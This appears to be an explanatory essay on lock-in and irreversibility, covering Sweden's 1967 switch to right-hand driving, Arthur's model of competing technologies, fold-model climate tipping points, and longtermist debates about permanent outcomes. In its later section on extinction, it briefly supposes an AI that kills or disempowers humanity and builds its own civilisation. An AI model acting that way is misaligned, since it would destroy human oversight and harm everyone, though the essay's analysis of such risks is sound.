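# Irreversible lock-in as a long-term risk: path dependence, tipping points and precaution

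## What makes an outcome irreversible or locked in

Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for some important feature of the world, such as a climate state, a technology, a political order or a set of values. Economists use the idea to explain why a market can stay with one technology when a better one is available. Energy analysts apply it to power stations and pipelines, and philosophers have more recently applied it to the whole future of civilisation. Much of the present interest comes from climate change and the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

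Some writers on lock-in think it is a distinct danger to the long-term future, while others think that almost nothing in human affairs stays fixed for long. They also disagree about policy. Some hold that even an uncertain chance of lock-in justifies precaution. They appeal to versions of the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a grave or irreversible harm is no reason to delay preventing it. Their critics answer that precaution needs no special rule, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis can already count quasi-option value. Economists use this term for the value of the information that people can still use because they did not take an irreversible step.

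These disputes are hard to follow while "irreversible", "path-dependent", "tipping point" and "locked in" pass for synonyms, as they often do.

### One traffic rule, four ideas

Swedes drove on the left until 3 September 1967. According to MoneyWeek's *Sweden switches to driving on right-hand side of the road*, this was awkward because the rest of mainland Europe drove on the right, people had to change sides at the borders with Norway and Finland, and virtually every car in Sweden was left-hand drive. The government first proposed a change in 1920 and met stiff resistance. Popular Science reports that 83 per cent voted against it in a 1955 referendum. The country switched anyway, and afterwards 57 per cent of Swedes viewed the change favourably.

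Path dependence means that a long-run outcome depends on the order or accidents of earlier events. Traffic flows equally well on either side of the road, so Sweden kept left for so long because of its history. Such a convention persists because of increasing returns, which means that an option's payoff grows as more people adopt it. The more drivers keep left, the more dangerous it is for the next one to keep right. The economist W. Brian Arthur built the best-known model of increasing returns.

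A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small further push causes a large, self-sustaining change. For example, drivers in a country with no traffic rule might be evenly split between the left and right sides of the road. Once slightly more than half keep right, the others have a reason to switch, and each driver who does strengthens that reason for the rest.

A change is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if people can undo it only at prohibitive cost or over a time much longer than the one that matters. Left-hand driving in Sweden was reversible, but switching to the right became more expensive with every delay. The estimated cost rose from about $3.2 million in 1943 to $43 million in 1959, and the switch eventually cost about $120 million, some 5 per cent of the country's annual spending on motor transport.

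Sweden's rule of driving on the left was not locked in, although it looked that way for almost half a century. It had survived repeated debate and won a lopsided vote, and a confident observer in 1955 might have called it permanent. Sweden changed sides in 1967. Because all its neighbours drive on the right, a switch back now looks far less likely than a switch ever did before 1967. Driving on the right is therefore the better candidate for lock-in, even though a government could in principle reverse it by the same means.

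### Irreversible over what time?

Climate science defines irreversibility relative to a timescale. The *Annex I Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a disturbed state as irreversible on a given timescale if recovery through natural processes takes substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". An older IPCC definition, quoted in The World's *The climate word of the day is ‘irreversible’* (2014), instead compared the recovery time with the time the system took to reach the disturbed state.

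The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose loggers clear a forest in a week and it needs sixty years to grow back. The older test counts the clearing as irreversible because regrowth takes far longer than the clearing did. Under the newer test, the result depends on the time horizon, so the clearing is irreversible for a village that must live from the forest over the next ten years but not for a planner who thinks in centuries. Now suppose a lake silts up over five hundred years and would need another five hundred to clear. The older test would not count this as irreversible, because recovery takes no longer than the silting did, but anyone concerned with the present century should count it as irreversible.

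The newer test is more useful for decisions because it requires anyone who calls a change irreversible to state a time horizon. Many people who use the term do not state one. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* found that 74.7 per cent of the scientific articles it analysed gave no explicit definition of these terms, although all of them used the terms substantively.

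Both IPCC definitions consider only natural recovery. Long-lived greenhouse gases affect the climate for decades to centuries after they are emitted, and over decades to a century, only deliberate removal can reduce the amount already in the air, according to the IPCC's *AR6 WGIII Annex I*. Warming from carbon dioxide is therefore largely irreversible in the IPCC's sense, although a society with enough removal capacity, and the willingness to pay for it, could lower the concentration. This possibility explains the interest in overshoot, a temporary rise above a limit or threshold followed by a return below it. In most of the overshoot pathways that the IPCC considers, the excess lasts from one decade to several. Returning to the earlier temperature would not necessarily restore everything lost during the overshoot.

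The build-up of carbon dioxide also shows that a change can be irreversible without a tipping point. It is slow and cumulative, and no single tonne sets off a sudden reorganisation. A system can also have a tipping point and still be reversible. Pressing a light switch gently does nothing until the lever passes the middle and snaps across, but a second press sends it back. The IPCC's definition of a tipping point allows for this, since it says that beyond the threshold a system reorganises "often abruptly and/or irreversibly", not always. Systems with hysteresis fall between the easily reversible and the irreversible, because they return to their earlier state only after being pushed back well past the point at which they tipped. A possible collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the ocean currents that carry warm water north, raises the questions of whether there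 is a threshold, how abrupt the change would be, and how far conditions would have to be pushed back to restore the flow.

### At what cost, and for whom?

Timescale is only part of what makes an outcome irreversible or locked in. An extinct species, a finished power station and an entrenched dictatorship are all hard to reverse, but for different reasons, and a remedy for one will not work for another.

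Extinction is a physical loss. The last animals of a species carried something that no longer exists anywhere, and neither money nor political will can restore it on any timescale people plan for. Burning the only copy of a manuscript is the same kind of loss on a smaller scale.

The power station's owner could close it tomorrow, but construction is a sunk cost, which closing the plant cannot recover. This changes the comparison with every later rival. Suppose a planned coal plant would produce electricity at 6 cents a unit, 3 to repay construction and 3 for fuel and staff. A wind farm at 5 cents would be cheaper. Once the coal plant is built, however, closing it saves only 3 cents a unit, so replacing it with the wind farm would raise costs. When this happens across a whole energy system, and regulations and habits have grown up around it, the result is carbon lock-in. The glossary of IPBES,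 the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, describes this under *carbon-lock-in phase* as the tendency of carbon-intensive systems to persist and to lock out lower-carbon alternatives, for linked technical, economic and institutional reasons. A tax, a subsidy or a cheaper wind farm can overcome the price barrier, and may leave the owner with a stranded asset, the IPCC's term for property that loses its value through unanticipated changes of this kind.

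An entrenched regime can persist even when a decree would be enough to change the law and might cost nothing, because no one who wants the change has the power to make it. An arrangement can also persist when everybody dislikes it but nobody can coordinate the others to leave it. Whether such a state is reversible depends on who is trying to reverse it. In 1966, when Sweden still drove on the left, a single driver who moved to the right would have caused a collision, but the government could move everyone in a day.

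### Three definitions of lock-in

In climate policy, "lock-in" has a fairly weak meaning. The IPCC uses the term wherever historic developments determine or constrain a system's future development, and it defines path dependence almost identically, as earlier decisions or events limiting later options. A power station with decades of life left easily meets this definition. Writers on the long-term future have proposed three stronger notions of lock-in.

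In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes, which destroy humanity's long-term potential, by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. He defines the last case by the ability to change course, since key aspects of the civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". *Value lock-in*, a reference entry on the online EA Forum, is stricter and requires that the values shaping the long-term future "can no longer be altered".

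Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in by probability in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). A feature is locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities keeping a non-trivial probability. If five constitutions each had a 20 per cent chance of governing the distant future, and some event leaves one of them at 96 per cent and the others at 1 per cent each, that event was a lock-in. The probabilities are those that a hyper-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like this one, while still treating the weather or the DNA of future people as random. A less informed person can therefore say without contradiction that an institution is "50% likely to be very stable", because they are unsure which verdict the observer would reach.

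Value lock-in occurs when the values held by those with power become locked in. Global value lock-in is an event before which many different values might have won among powerful actors, and after which all such actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to adopt others. It need not last forever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use the term for anything that lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the long-run future is.

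In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in". He applies it to effects that could easily not have occurred had history gone differently, that last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change the expected value of the future. Lock-in is then a high degree of path dependence. He considers the probability-based definition of lock-in the best one available, but notes that it has no sharp boundary, since nobody has fixed how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant".

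One example shows how the three differ. Suppose a ruler commands every army and court in the world and has imposed a state religion. She could abolish it by decree tomorrow, but she never will, because she is devout and has made sure that her successors will be too.

The religion is almost impossible for the ruler's subjects to change, but she could easily change it herself, so it is not locked in on the forum's wording. A defender of the ability-based view can reply that her character makes a change of course all but impossible, but "impossible" here means only "extremely improbable", so this reply relies on a definition based on probability, not ability. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman rejected Ord's definition because it requires deciding which entities have which options, and that is often hard to decide for beings built to dislike certain changes. An AI system made to enforce a constitution,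 for example, might have every technical means of rewriting it. MacAskill makes the same point, and he counts rulers who could change course but won't among the central cases that "lock-in" should capture.

On the probability-based definition, her accession was the lock-in if the world's religious future was open before she took power and is all but settled now. That she could in theory change her mind makes no difference, because the informed observer has already taken it into account. The paper describes her regime as stable in the face of everything except certain people's decisions.

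MacAskill's phrase also covers the devout ruler, provided that someone else might easily have won and that her religion makes the future predictably better or worse. If she is less resolute, her rise still fits his phrase but not the probability-based definition. A world dictator might later cede power or rethink her values, as MacAskill allows, so a wide range of futures could stay open. He still regards her rise as clearly a persistently path-dependent event, since it makes permanent entrenchment more likely. Suppose a good long-run future is worth 1 and a bad one 0, and her rise cuts the chance of the good one from 60 to 40 per cent. The expected value falls from 0.6 to 0.4, but nothing is locked in, because the uncertainty is unchanged, with a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 before and after.

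Lock-in could also be defined as a state that persists. The mathematical equivalent is an absorbing state, which a process can enter but not leave. In the notes that Forethought published with his essay, MacAskill finds this definition too broad or too narrow, depending on how "state" is described. A free and happy utopia lasting thousands of years would count as locked in if the description were loose enough. If the description is too strict, the definition misses a society that can never escape a cycle of boom and bust, because its condition keeps changing. It also misses turning points, such as whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligent AI arrives. That could matter forever, even if the winner's system of government later changed beyond recognition.

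The probability-based definition is the most useful of the three. It covers the devout ruler without requiring us to settle what she is "able" to do, and it distinguishes lock-in from smaller changes in probability. MacAskill's broader term is better for asking whether an action today has lasting effects of any kind. The two terms can be used together, as in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which reserves "lock-in" for arrangements that become effectively permanent.

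### Lock-in can be good

Under the probability-based definition, lock-in can be good, bad or neutral. Human extinction is a lock-in, and so would be a lasting guarantee of basic human rights. If every country permanently adopted driving on the right, that lock-in would be neutral, or nearly so. Ord uses the term more negatively because he is classifying catastrophes, and the word has kept that negative connotation.

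Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that this neutrality has a drawback. Their definition does not distinguish between a rash decision to fix one person's current best guess about how society should look and the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time. Such a society remains open to argument, and is unlikely to change its mind only because it has already heard most of the arguments. The probabilities might be identical in both cases, though most people would think the rash decision a disaster and the settled view something like wisdom.

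Some stability may even be necessary to prevent worse kinds. A society that wanted to rule out permanent tyranny would have to make that prohibition last, perhaps by much the same means a tyrant would use. The authors suggest that a good institution might resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. *Beyond Existential Risk* likewise treats lock-in as something people can postpone or improve as well as prevent. It recommends wide moral discussion before anyone settles the terms for good, and reauthorisation clauses that would require the parties to major treaties on digital rights and space resources to decide again.

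## Two models of how lock-in arises

Most explanations of how several possible futures narrow to one draw on two small mathematical models. In W. Brian Arthur's model of competing technologies, a run of accidents permanently decides which technology dominates the market. In the fold model, which climate scientists use for tipping points, slowly growing pressure makes a system jump to a new state from which it does not easily return. Each model shows what would have to be true for lock-in to happen, but neither can show that a particular market or ocean current meets those conditions.

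### Arthur's competing technologies

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, began with drivers who have no rule of the road, as in the earlier example, then built a model of the same process that he could solve. According to IIASA, the research institute near Vienna that issued the working paper, the work was so unorthodox that publication took six years and 14 rewrites. It appeared in a journal as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

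Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People adopt one at a time, each when their old machine wears out, and they keep what they choose. They cannot wait to see which technology does better. Nobody owns either technology, so no firm can cut its price to win the market. Half the adopters, the R type, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S type, prefer B. Both types also gain from earlier adoptions, because a technology improves as people gain experience with it. If nA and nB people have already adopted A and B, the payoffs are:

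| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-adopter | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S-adopter | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Here aR is larger than bR and bS is larger than aS, which reflects the natural preferences. The numbers r and s are the value of each earlier adoption, and both are positive under increasing returns.

An observer knows everything in the table but not the order in which people will arrive. Arthur calls the events that determine that order "historical small events", meaning events too fine for the observer's model to capture. His argument doesn't require the order to be purely random, only that, to the observer, the next person is as likely to be R as S.

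While the technologies are close, each R-adopter takes A and each S-adopter takes B. A's lead, nA − nB, therefore moves up or down by one with equal probability, like the running score in a coin-tossing game. This is a random walk. It changes character when one technology gets far enough ahead to win over people who naturally prefer the other. An S-adopter switches to A when

aS + s·nA > bS + s·nB,

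which rearranges to

nA − nB > (bS − aS)/s.

The right-hand side is the strength of the S-adopters' preference for B divided by the value of one earlier adoption. Once A's lead passes this barrier, both types choose A, so the lead can only grow. Likewise, R-adopters switch to B when B's lead exceeds (aR − bR)/r. Both barriers are absorbing, meaning the walk cannot return after crossing one.

Suppose an R-adopter gets 1.0 from A and 0.8 from B, plus 0.01 for each earlier adopter of the technology chosen. An S-adopter gets 0.8 from A and 1.0 from B, plus the same bonus. The barrier is 0.2/0.01 = 20. At a lead of exactly 20 the payoffs tie, so if people break ties by natural preference, the market locks in at a lead of 21. A fair random walk takes an average of n² steps to first get n steps from its starting point in either direction, so lock-in takes an average of 21² = 441 adoptions, and each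 technology is equally likely to win.

The outcome is path-dependent because the same adopters can produce different results if they arrive in a different order. If 21 R-adopters arrive first and 21 S-adopters follow, the R-adopters give A a lead of 21, which makes A the better choice for the S-adopters too, and all 42 adopt A. If the S-adopters come first, all 42 adopt B. If the two types alternate, each technology gets 21 adopters and the market is still open.

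No single adoption need decide which technology wins. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical appendix on the model, treats the competition as a case of "gambler's ruin", the problem of which of two gamblers runs out of money first. In the example, when A leads by 10, it is 31 steps from B's barrier and 11 from its own, so its chance of winning is 31/42, or about 74 per cent. On the probability-based definition, lock-in here happens gradually and is already far along when a technology crosses its barrier.

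### The price of going back

The barrier is absorbing only as long as nobody intervenes. Suppose B is ahead by 500 and a government wants the next R-adopter to choose A. B's lead is worth 500 × 0.01 = 5.0 to that person, and their natural preference for A offsets 0.2 of it, so the subsidy has to exceed 4.8, or 24 times that preference. An S-adopter would need more than 5.2.

Reopening the market would take 480 subsidized adoptions of A in a row, to cut B's lead from 500 to 20. If the government could tailor each payment to the adopter, the total would be about 1,250, and A would still have only a 1-in-42 chance of winning without further help. When B locked in, with a lead of 21, a single subsidy of just over 0.01 to an R-adopter would have reopened the market. The cost of reopening it rises roughly with the square of the lead, so delay is even more expensive here than it was for Sweden's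 road planners.

Arthur concluded that timing is all-important under increasing returns. A government that clearly favours one technology should tilt the process towards it at the outset. A government that wants to keep two competing technologies in balance is on a "razor-edge", since a small subsidy to the one behind has no effect and a large one drives out the leader. He also saw that early action is difficult because exploring many unknown technologies costs money and their eventual payoffs may be hard to judge.

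### Four properties, and what they depend on

One of the four properties Arthur identified in choice under increasing returns is that the outcome may be inefficient, even if every adopter chooses rationally. Suppose everyone has the same preferences, and option A yields a benefit of 1.0 plus 0.01 for each earlier adopter of A, while option B yields 0.8 plus 0.03 for each earlier adopter of B. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. After 100 adoptions, A yields 2.0 to the next person. If those 100 people had all chosen B, it would yield 3.8.

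The outcome is also inflexible, because a small tax or subsidy has no effect after lock-in. It is unpredictable, because someone who knows every preference and payoff can foresee that one technology will take the whole market, but not which one. Finally, the process Arthur describes is non-ergodic, meaning that small early events do not average out and different histories can lead to different long-run results.

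All four properties disappear if returns diminish, as they do for hydroelectric power when the good dam sites run out. If the numbers stay the same but each earlier adoption of a technology subtracts 0.01 from its payoff, even R-adopters prefer B once A is 21 ahead, and A's lead shrinks again. The barriers now reflect the random walk instead of absorbing it. After 10,000 adoptions, neither technology can have more than about 50.1 per cent of the market, whatever the order of arrival, and a small subsidy still influences later choices.

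Arthur found the same behaviour with more than two technologies and with unequal numbers of each type of adopter, and in the 1989 version he adds that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse. But increasing returns lock a market in only if they can grow large enough to outweigh differences in adopters' preferences. Suppose that in the worked example only the first 15 adopters of each technology improve it. Experience can then add at most 0.15, which is less than the preference of 0.2, so A and B share the market indefinitely.

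Chance also matters less when one side has a steady advantage, even if returns increase just as strongly. If 55 per cent of arrivals are R-adopters instead of half, the gambler's-ruin formula gives A a 98.5 per cent chance of winning.

### Increasing returns and path dependence are different things

Writers on path dependence often treat evidence of increasing returns as evidence that history could have gone another way. Scott Page, a complex systems researcher at the University of Michigan, proved in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (2005) that neither implies the other. He used urns of coloured balls, in which each draw changes the contents and therefore the odds of later draws. Increasing returns here means that drawing a colour makes it more likely next time.

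The standard example is the Pólya urn. It starts with one maroon and one brown ball, and each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. The urn has increasing returns. It is also path dependent, because the long-run share of maroon can settle at any value, depending on the early draws. The fact that both properties occur together here helps explain why people confuse them.

Page shows path dependence without increasing returns using an urn that starts with one ball each of red, maroon, green and brown. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one, while green and brown add each other in the same way. Drawing a colour always makes that colour less likely next time. After a first red draw, red's chance falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 5. But if red and maroon are counted as one colour, and green and brown as another, the process is an ordinary Pólya urn, so the long-run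 balance between the two pairs still depends on the early draws. Institutions that support one another could have this effect even if none of them directly encourages more of its own kind.

In another of his urns, returns increase but history does not matter. The urn starts with one maroon and two brown balls. Drawing maroon adds one ball of each colour, so a first draw of maroon raises its share from a third to two-fifths. Drawing brown adds a batch of brown balls that gets larger every round. Drawing either colour therefore makes that colour more likely to be drawn again, but brown's advantage is so great that its share always approaches 100 per cent.

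Page thought the petrol car was a real case of this kind. He argued that petrol, steam and electric cars all had increasing returns, but petrol's were by far the largest, so it would win every time even if history were rerun a million times. Arthur had suggested that petrol beat steam because of a small, temporary lead between 1896 and 1898. Page and Arthur agree about the mathematics, and only historical evidence can show which of them is right.

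Page also pointed to a theorem that limits how often history can matter in the long run. If a process has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and it can get from any state to any other, however improbably, then its long-run distribution of outcomes does not depend on its past. Permanent lock-in therefore requires at least one of these conditions to fail. In Arthur's model the last one fails, because no series of arrivals leads back across the barriers. The theorem is a weaker objection to claims about very long but finite lock-in, since a process may take much longer to reach its long-run distribution than any period people care about.

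### The fold model of tipping

Chance played the main part in Arthur's market. The fold model needs no chance at all. Its simplest version is a single equation:

dx/dt = m + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, dx/dt is the rate at which it changes, and m is the outside pressure on it. For an ice sheet, x might stand for the loss of ice and m for global warming, both rescaled so that they have no units. The term x is a self-reinforcing feedback, since a displacement from zero causes further movement in the same direction. The term −x³ opposes that movement, weakly near zero and strongly further out, and keeps the displacement from growing without limit.

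The system is at rest when the right-hand side is zero. Without outside pressure, this happens at −1, 0 and 1. The states at −1 and 1 are stable, meaning the system returns to them after a small disturbance. The state at 0 is unstable, like a ball balanced on a hilltop between two valleys, and a small disturbance sends the system toward −1 or 1.

As m rises slowly with the system in the lower valley, the valley and the hilltop move towards each other. At m = 0.3 they are at about −0.79 and −0.34. The rest states satisfy m = x³ − x, and this curve turns where 3x² − 1 = 0, at x = ±0.577, where m = ∓0.385. At m = 0.385, therefore, the lower valley and the hilltop merge at x = −0.577 and disappear, which mathematicians call a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. A slight further increase in m sends the system to the only remaining stable state, near x = 1.155.

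Lowering m back to 0.38 does not undo the jump, because the upper valley still exists there. It exists all the way down to m = −0.385, where it disappears in its turn and the system falls back to about −1.155. Between the two thresholds the state depends on where the system has come from:

| Pressure m | State while m rises | State while m falls |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| −0.3 | −1.13 | 0.79 |
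| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 1.13 |
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

This is hysteresis, and it makes the jump much harder to reverse than to cause. Raising m from 0.38 to 0.39 tips the system, but reversing the jump requires lowering m by more than 0.77. If m cannot go that low, the jump is irreversible in practice. For example, if a society could bring m back to zero but no further, the system would settle at 1 instead of returning to −1, where it started.

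Climate researchers use this equation as a building block. *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model* (Bdolach, Kurths and Yanchuk, 2025) uses a version of it for each of six parts of the climate system, including the Greenland ice sheet, the Amazon rainforest and the AMOC, and links them so that one tipping can make another more or less likely. Fitting such a model to a real system takes only a few numbers. The version in *A simple dynamical system for representing climate tipping points with hysteresis* (Huntingford, Ritchie and Clarke, 2026) has five: the warming at which the system tips, the lower warming at which it returns, its extent at each of those points, and its inertia. Scientists may not be able to measure these numbers for real climate thresholds.

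### Why a brief overshoot may be safe

The lower valley disappears at the threshold, m = 0.385, but the system takes time to leave that spot. Just above the threshold, the forces on it nearly cancel. If m stays at 0.395, a system that starts where the valley vanished moves at a speed of only 0.01 at first and takes about 13 units of time to reach x = 1. By comparison, a small disturbance at m = 0 mostly dies away within one unit. If m falls back below the threshold soon enough, the valley reappears while the system is still close by, and the system slides back in.

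Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how soon is soon enough. Let R be the greatest height of the overshoot above the threshold and t the time spent above it. For small, slow overshoots the system escapes tipping if

d·R·t² ≤ 16,

where d depends on how quickly the system recovers from disturbances near the threshold. In the equation above d is 4√3, so R·t² must not exceed about 2.3. An overshoot that peaks at 0.01 can last about 15 units of time, and one that peaks at 0.04 only half as long. The authors tested the rule on a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon, in which the monsoon shuts down if the land reflects too much sunlight. The simulated monsoon recovered from an overshoot of 0.02 that lasted 11 time units, but not from one of 0.03 that lasted 13.3.

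The rule is too generous for large overshoots. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) shows that the safe time then shrinks faster as the height grows. Quadrupling the height may cut the safe time to as little as a quarter, rather than a half. Systems also differ greatly in their inertia. Huntingford and his co-authors note that a large ice sheet is more likely to survive an overshoot than a coral reef, which responds quickly. One system can also push another over its threshold for a while, and *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) provides a similar test for this case.

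### Tipping by threshold, by noise and by rate

So far the system has tipped only because m stayed above a threshold for too long. In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) distinguished this from tipping caused by random fluctuations and tipping caused by pressure that changes too quickly, both of which can happen while the pressure is still below the threshold.

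In the fold model, noise can tip the system by pushing it over the hilltop between the two valleys. At m = 0, a disturbance has to carry the system from −1 past the hilltop at 0. At m = 0.3, it has to carry the system from −0.79 past −0.34, which is less than half as far. The danger grows well before m reaches the threshold, so a pressure that never crosses it may still be unsafe. Noise can also push the system back over the hilltop. If the noise continues forever at a fixed m, the system keeps returning to both valleys and its starting point stops mattering, as in the processes covered by Page's theorem. But if the noise is weak, the wait between crossings can be extremely long.

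Tipping by rate is less intuitive. In *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (2023), Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues explain it with a ball lying in a valley. Changing conditions shift the whole landscape sideways. If it shifts slowly, the ball rolls along with the valley. If it shifts quickly and far enough, the neighbouring hilltop passes under the ball before it can follow the valley, and the ball rolls down the far side. The valley never disappears, so no level of pressure is dangerous in itself.

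Ashwin and his co-authors give a simple example:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

At every fixed value of λ, the system has a stable state at x = −λ − √μ. As λ rises, that state moves down and the system follows it with a lag. The system can keep up if λ rises at a rate below μ. If λ keeps rising at a rate above μ, the system can't keep pace at any lag, and x runs away. With μ = 1, for example, the system can follow a steady rise of 0.9 per unit of time, but a steady rise of 1.1 eventually makes x run away.

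The plain fold equation cannot tip in this way, because its hilltop never moves past a place where the lower valley used to be. The model has to be tilted so that the valleys shift further as the pressure changes. In the tilted version, a rapid reversal can itself cause tipping, which complicates the advice to end an overshoot as fast as possible. Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues found that for some small overshoots, the system tips when the pressure rises and falls slowly, does not tip when the change is somewhat faster, tips again when it is faster than that, and does not tip when it is very fast. They also describe a near-blackout in England after a football semi-final in 1990. Grid controllers had prepared for high demand, but the match went to extra time and penalties, and when it ended demand rose too quickly for them to react.

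Crossing a threshold and tipping are therefore different events. A system can cross a threshold without tipping, tip long after crossing, or tip without crossing at all. For this reason, *To tip or not to tip* (Börner and Dijkstra, 2026) defines tipping as a lasting, disproportionate change in the system driven by self-amplifying feedback, and leaves irreversibility out of the definition. Even a system with no tipping point can seem to show hysteresis if the pressure reverses faster than the system responds, so an observer may need to wait before concluding that it is stuck.

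### How the two kinds of lock-in compare

In Arthur's model, chance selects the outcome and adoption holds it in place, so an observer knows that the market will lock in but not which technology will win. In the fold model, steady pressure triggers the change and feedback holds it. Without noise, anyone who knows the threshold and the course of the pressure can predict the result, but the threshold is hard to find.

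The best time to act also differs between the models. In Arthur's market, a small push has the most influence at the start, when neither technology is far ahead. In the fold model, an early push achieves nothing unless someone keeps it up, because the system settles wherever the current pressure puts it. The outcome depends on whether the pressure stays below the threshold or comes back down soon after crossing it.

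The models also differ in how the difficulty of reversal changes over time. In Arthur's market it rises with every new adopter and has no upper limit, but in the fold model it stops rising once the system has settled in its new state, because the pressure must fall below −0.385 whether the jump happened ten years ago or ten thousand. A later generation with better means of reducing the pressure could therefore still bring the system back.

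## The case that lock-in is a distinct long-term risk

Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord, William MacAskill, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that humanity could lose most of its future's potential value without dying out. A permanent world tyranny is the usual example. They write mainly for a debate about longtermism, the view that what people ought to do now depends mostly on effects in the far future, so they have to explain how anything people do this century could still matter in a million years.

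### The washing-out objection

The notes to MacAskill's essay for Forethought define an action's effects as washed out by a given date if the action makes at most a negligible predictable difference to how good things are at any later time. According to the objection, the effects of almost every action wash out. A law passed today may matter a great deal for fifty years, but later governments amend it, and after ten thousand years nobody could say whether it made the world better.

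In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that nobody can justifiably believe that an action available today will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion years from now. One of his arguments is that small risks compound. Suppose humanity secures good values and nearly eliminates the risk of extinction, so that each later million years carries only a 1 per cent chance of undoing the gain. The chance that the gain lasts a billion years, or a thousand such periods, is 0.99 multiplied by itself a thousand times, which is about 0.004 per cent.

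People who accept the objection often make an exception for extinction. Extinction is permanent, so reducing the risk seems to raise the chance that any civilisation exists in the far future. On this view, anyone who cares about the distant future should work on survival rather than on improving the quality of what follows.

### Why extinction is less special than it looks

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill replies that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation before Earth becomes uninhabitable, hundreds of millions of years from now. Even if all life on Earth ended, he thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If both chances are 50 per cent and independent, the region stays empty in only one case out of four. Preventing extinction would then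 mostly affect who lives here, rather than whether anyone does. If the replacements would be as good as a human civilisation on average, preventing extinction is worth about 75 per cent less in the long run than it first appeared. The odds are guesses, but the argument works as long as they are well above zero.

AI takeover makes the exception even harder to defend. An AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably go on to build a civilisation of its own, so anyone who thinks takeover would be bad in the long run is judging that the difference between a human civilisation and an AI one will last. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow this judgement but rule out similar ones, such as that it matters in the long run whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world. A critic could object that human societies resemble one another far more than they would resemble an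 AI society. MacAskill answers that human futures that are equally easy to imagine today could still differ enormously in value.

*Beyond Existential Risk*, the Forethought paper, argues that someone who believes only extinction has lasting effects should aim only to maximise the chance that some civilisation descended from ours survives. An AI civilisation would count as such a descendant, so this person would have no long-term reason to work on keeping AI under human control, which Ord ranks as the highest priority.

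These arguments undermine the case for treating extinction as an exception, but they do not refute the objection, since a consistent sceptic could conclude that the effects of extinction wash out too. MacAskill therefore also needs to show that some events have lasting effects.

### What a lasting effect requires

MacAskill's three conditions for persistent path dependence apply here: the effect must be avoidable, lasting and predictably good or bad. Persistence alone is easy to achieve. The philosopher Christian Tarsney points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground will probably still be there in a million years but make no difference to anyone.

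Tarsney also shows that an action has a long-term effect only if the alternative would also have lasted. If a campaign wins a legal right that another campaign would have won fifty years later, the first campaign's effect lasts fifty years, even if the right lasts forever.

Greaves and MacAskill had earlier answered the objection in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* by pointing to attractor states, which a civilisation tends to stay in once it reaches them, including some that do not involve extinction. MacAskill's newer list of candidates includes institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power, rulers who never die, and space settlement. For example, if star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill grants that this alone would not amount to lock-in, because ideas could still spread among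 the owners.

The future could become fixed even though past societies have changed constantly. MacAskill illustrates this by comparing history to a roulette wheel, whose ball moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. To argue that civilisation is in fact slowing down like the wheel, he relies mainly on the technical argument about AGI.

Predictability is the hardest condition to meet. Schwitzgebel argues that people cannot justifiably say whether even a nuclear war would do more harm than good over a billion years. MacAskill's strongest counterexample is a world dictatorship. He expects the people who seize such power to be more sadistic, narcissistic and manipulative than average, and a dictator would never have to listen to opposing arguments. We can reasonably predict that such a dictator would make the future worse for as long as their influence lasts. The rivalry between the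 United States and China is a weaker example, because MacAskill argues only that it matters who wins, without saying which winner would be better.

Overall, he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If a good future is worth 1, a bad one 0, and the odds are even, the variance is 0.25, and a fall of a third brings it to about 0.167. This could happen if there were a one-in-three chance that the outcome is completely settled this century and a two-in-three chance that the odds stay even. It could also happen if the odds were certain to move from 50–50 to about 79–21 in one direction or the other. The estimate is therefore compatible with a modest chance of complete lock-in or with no chance of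 it.

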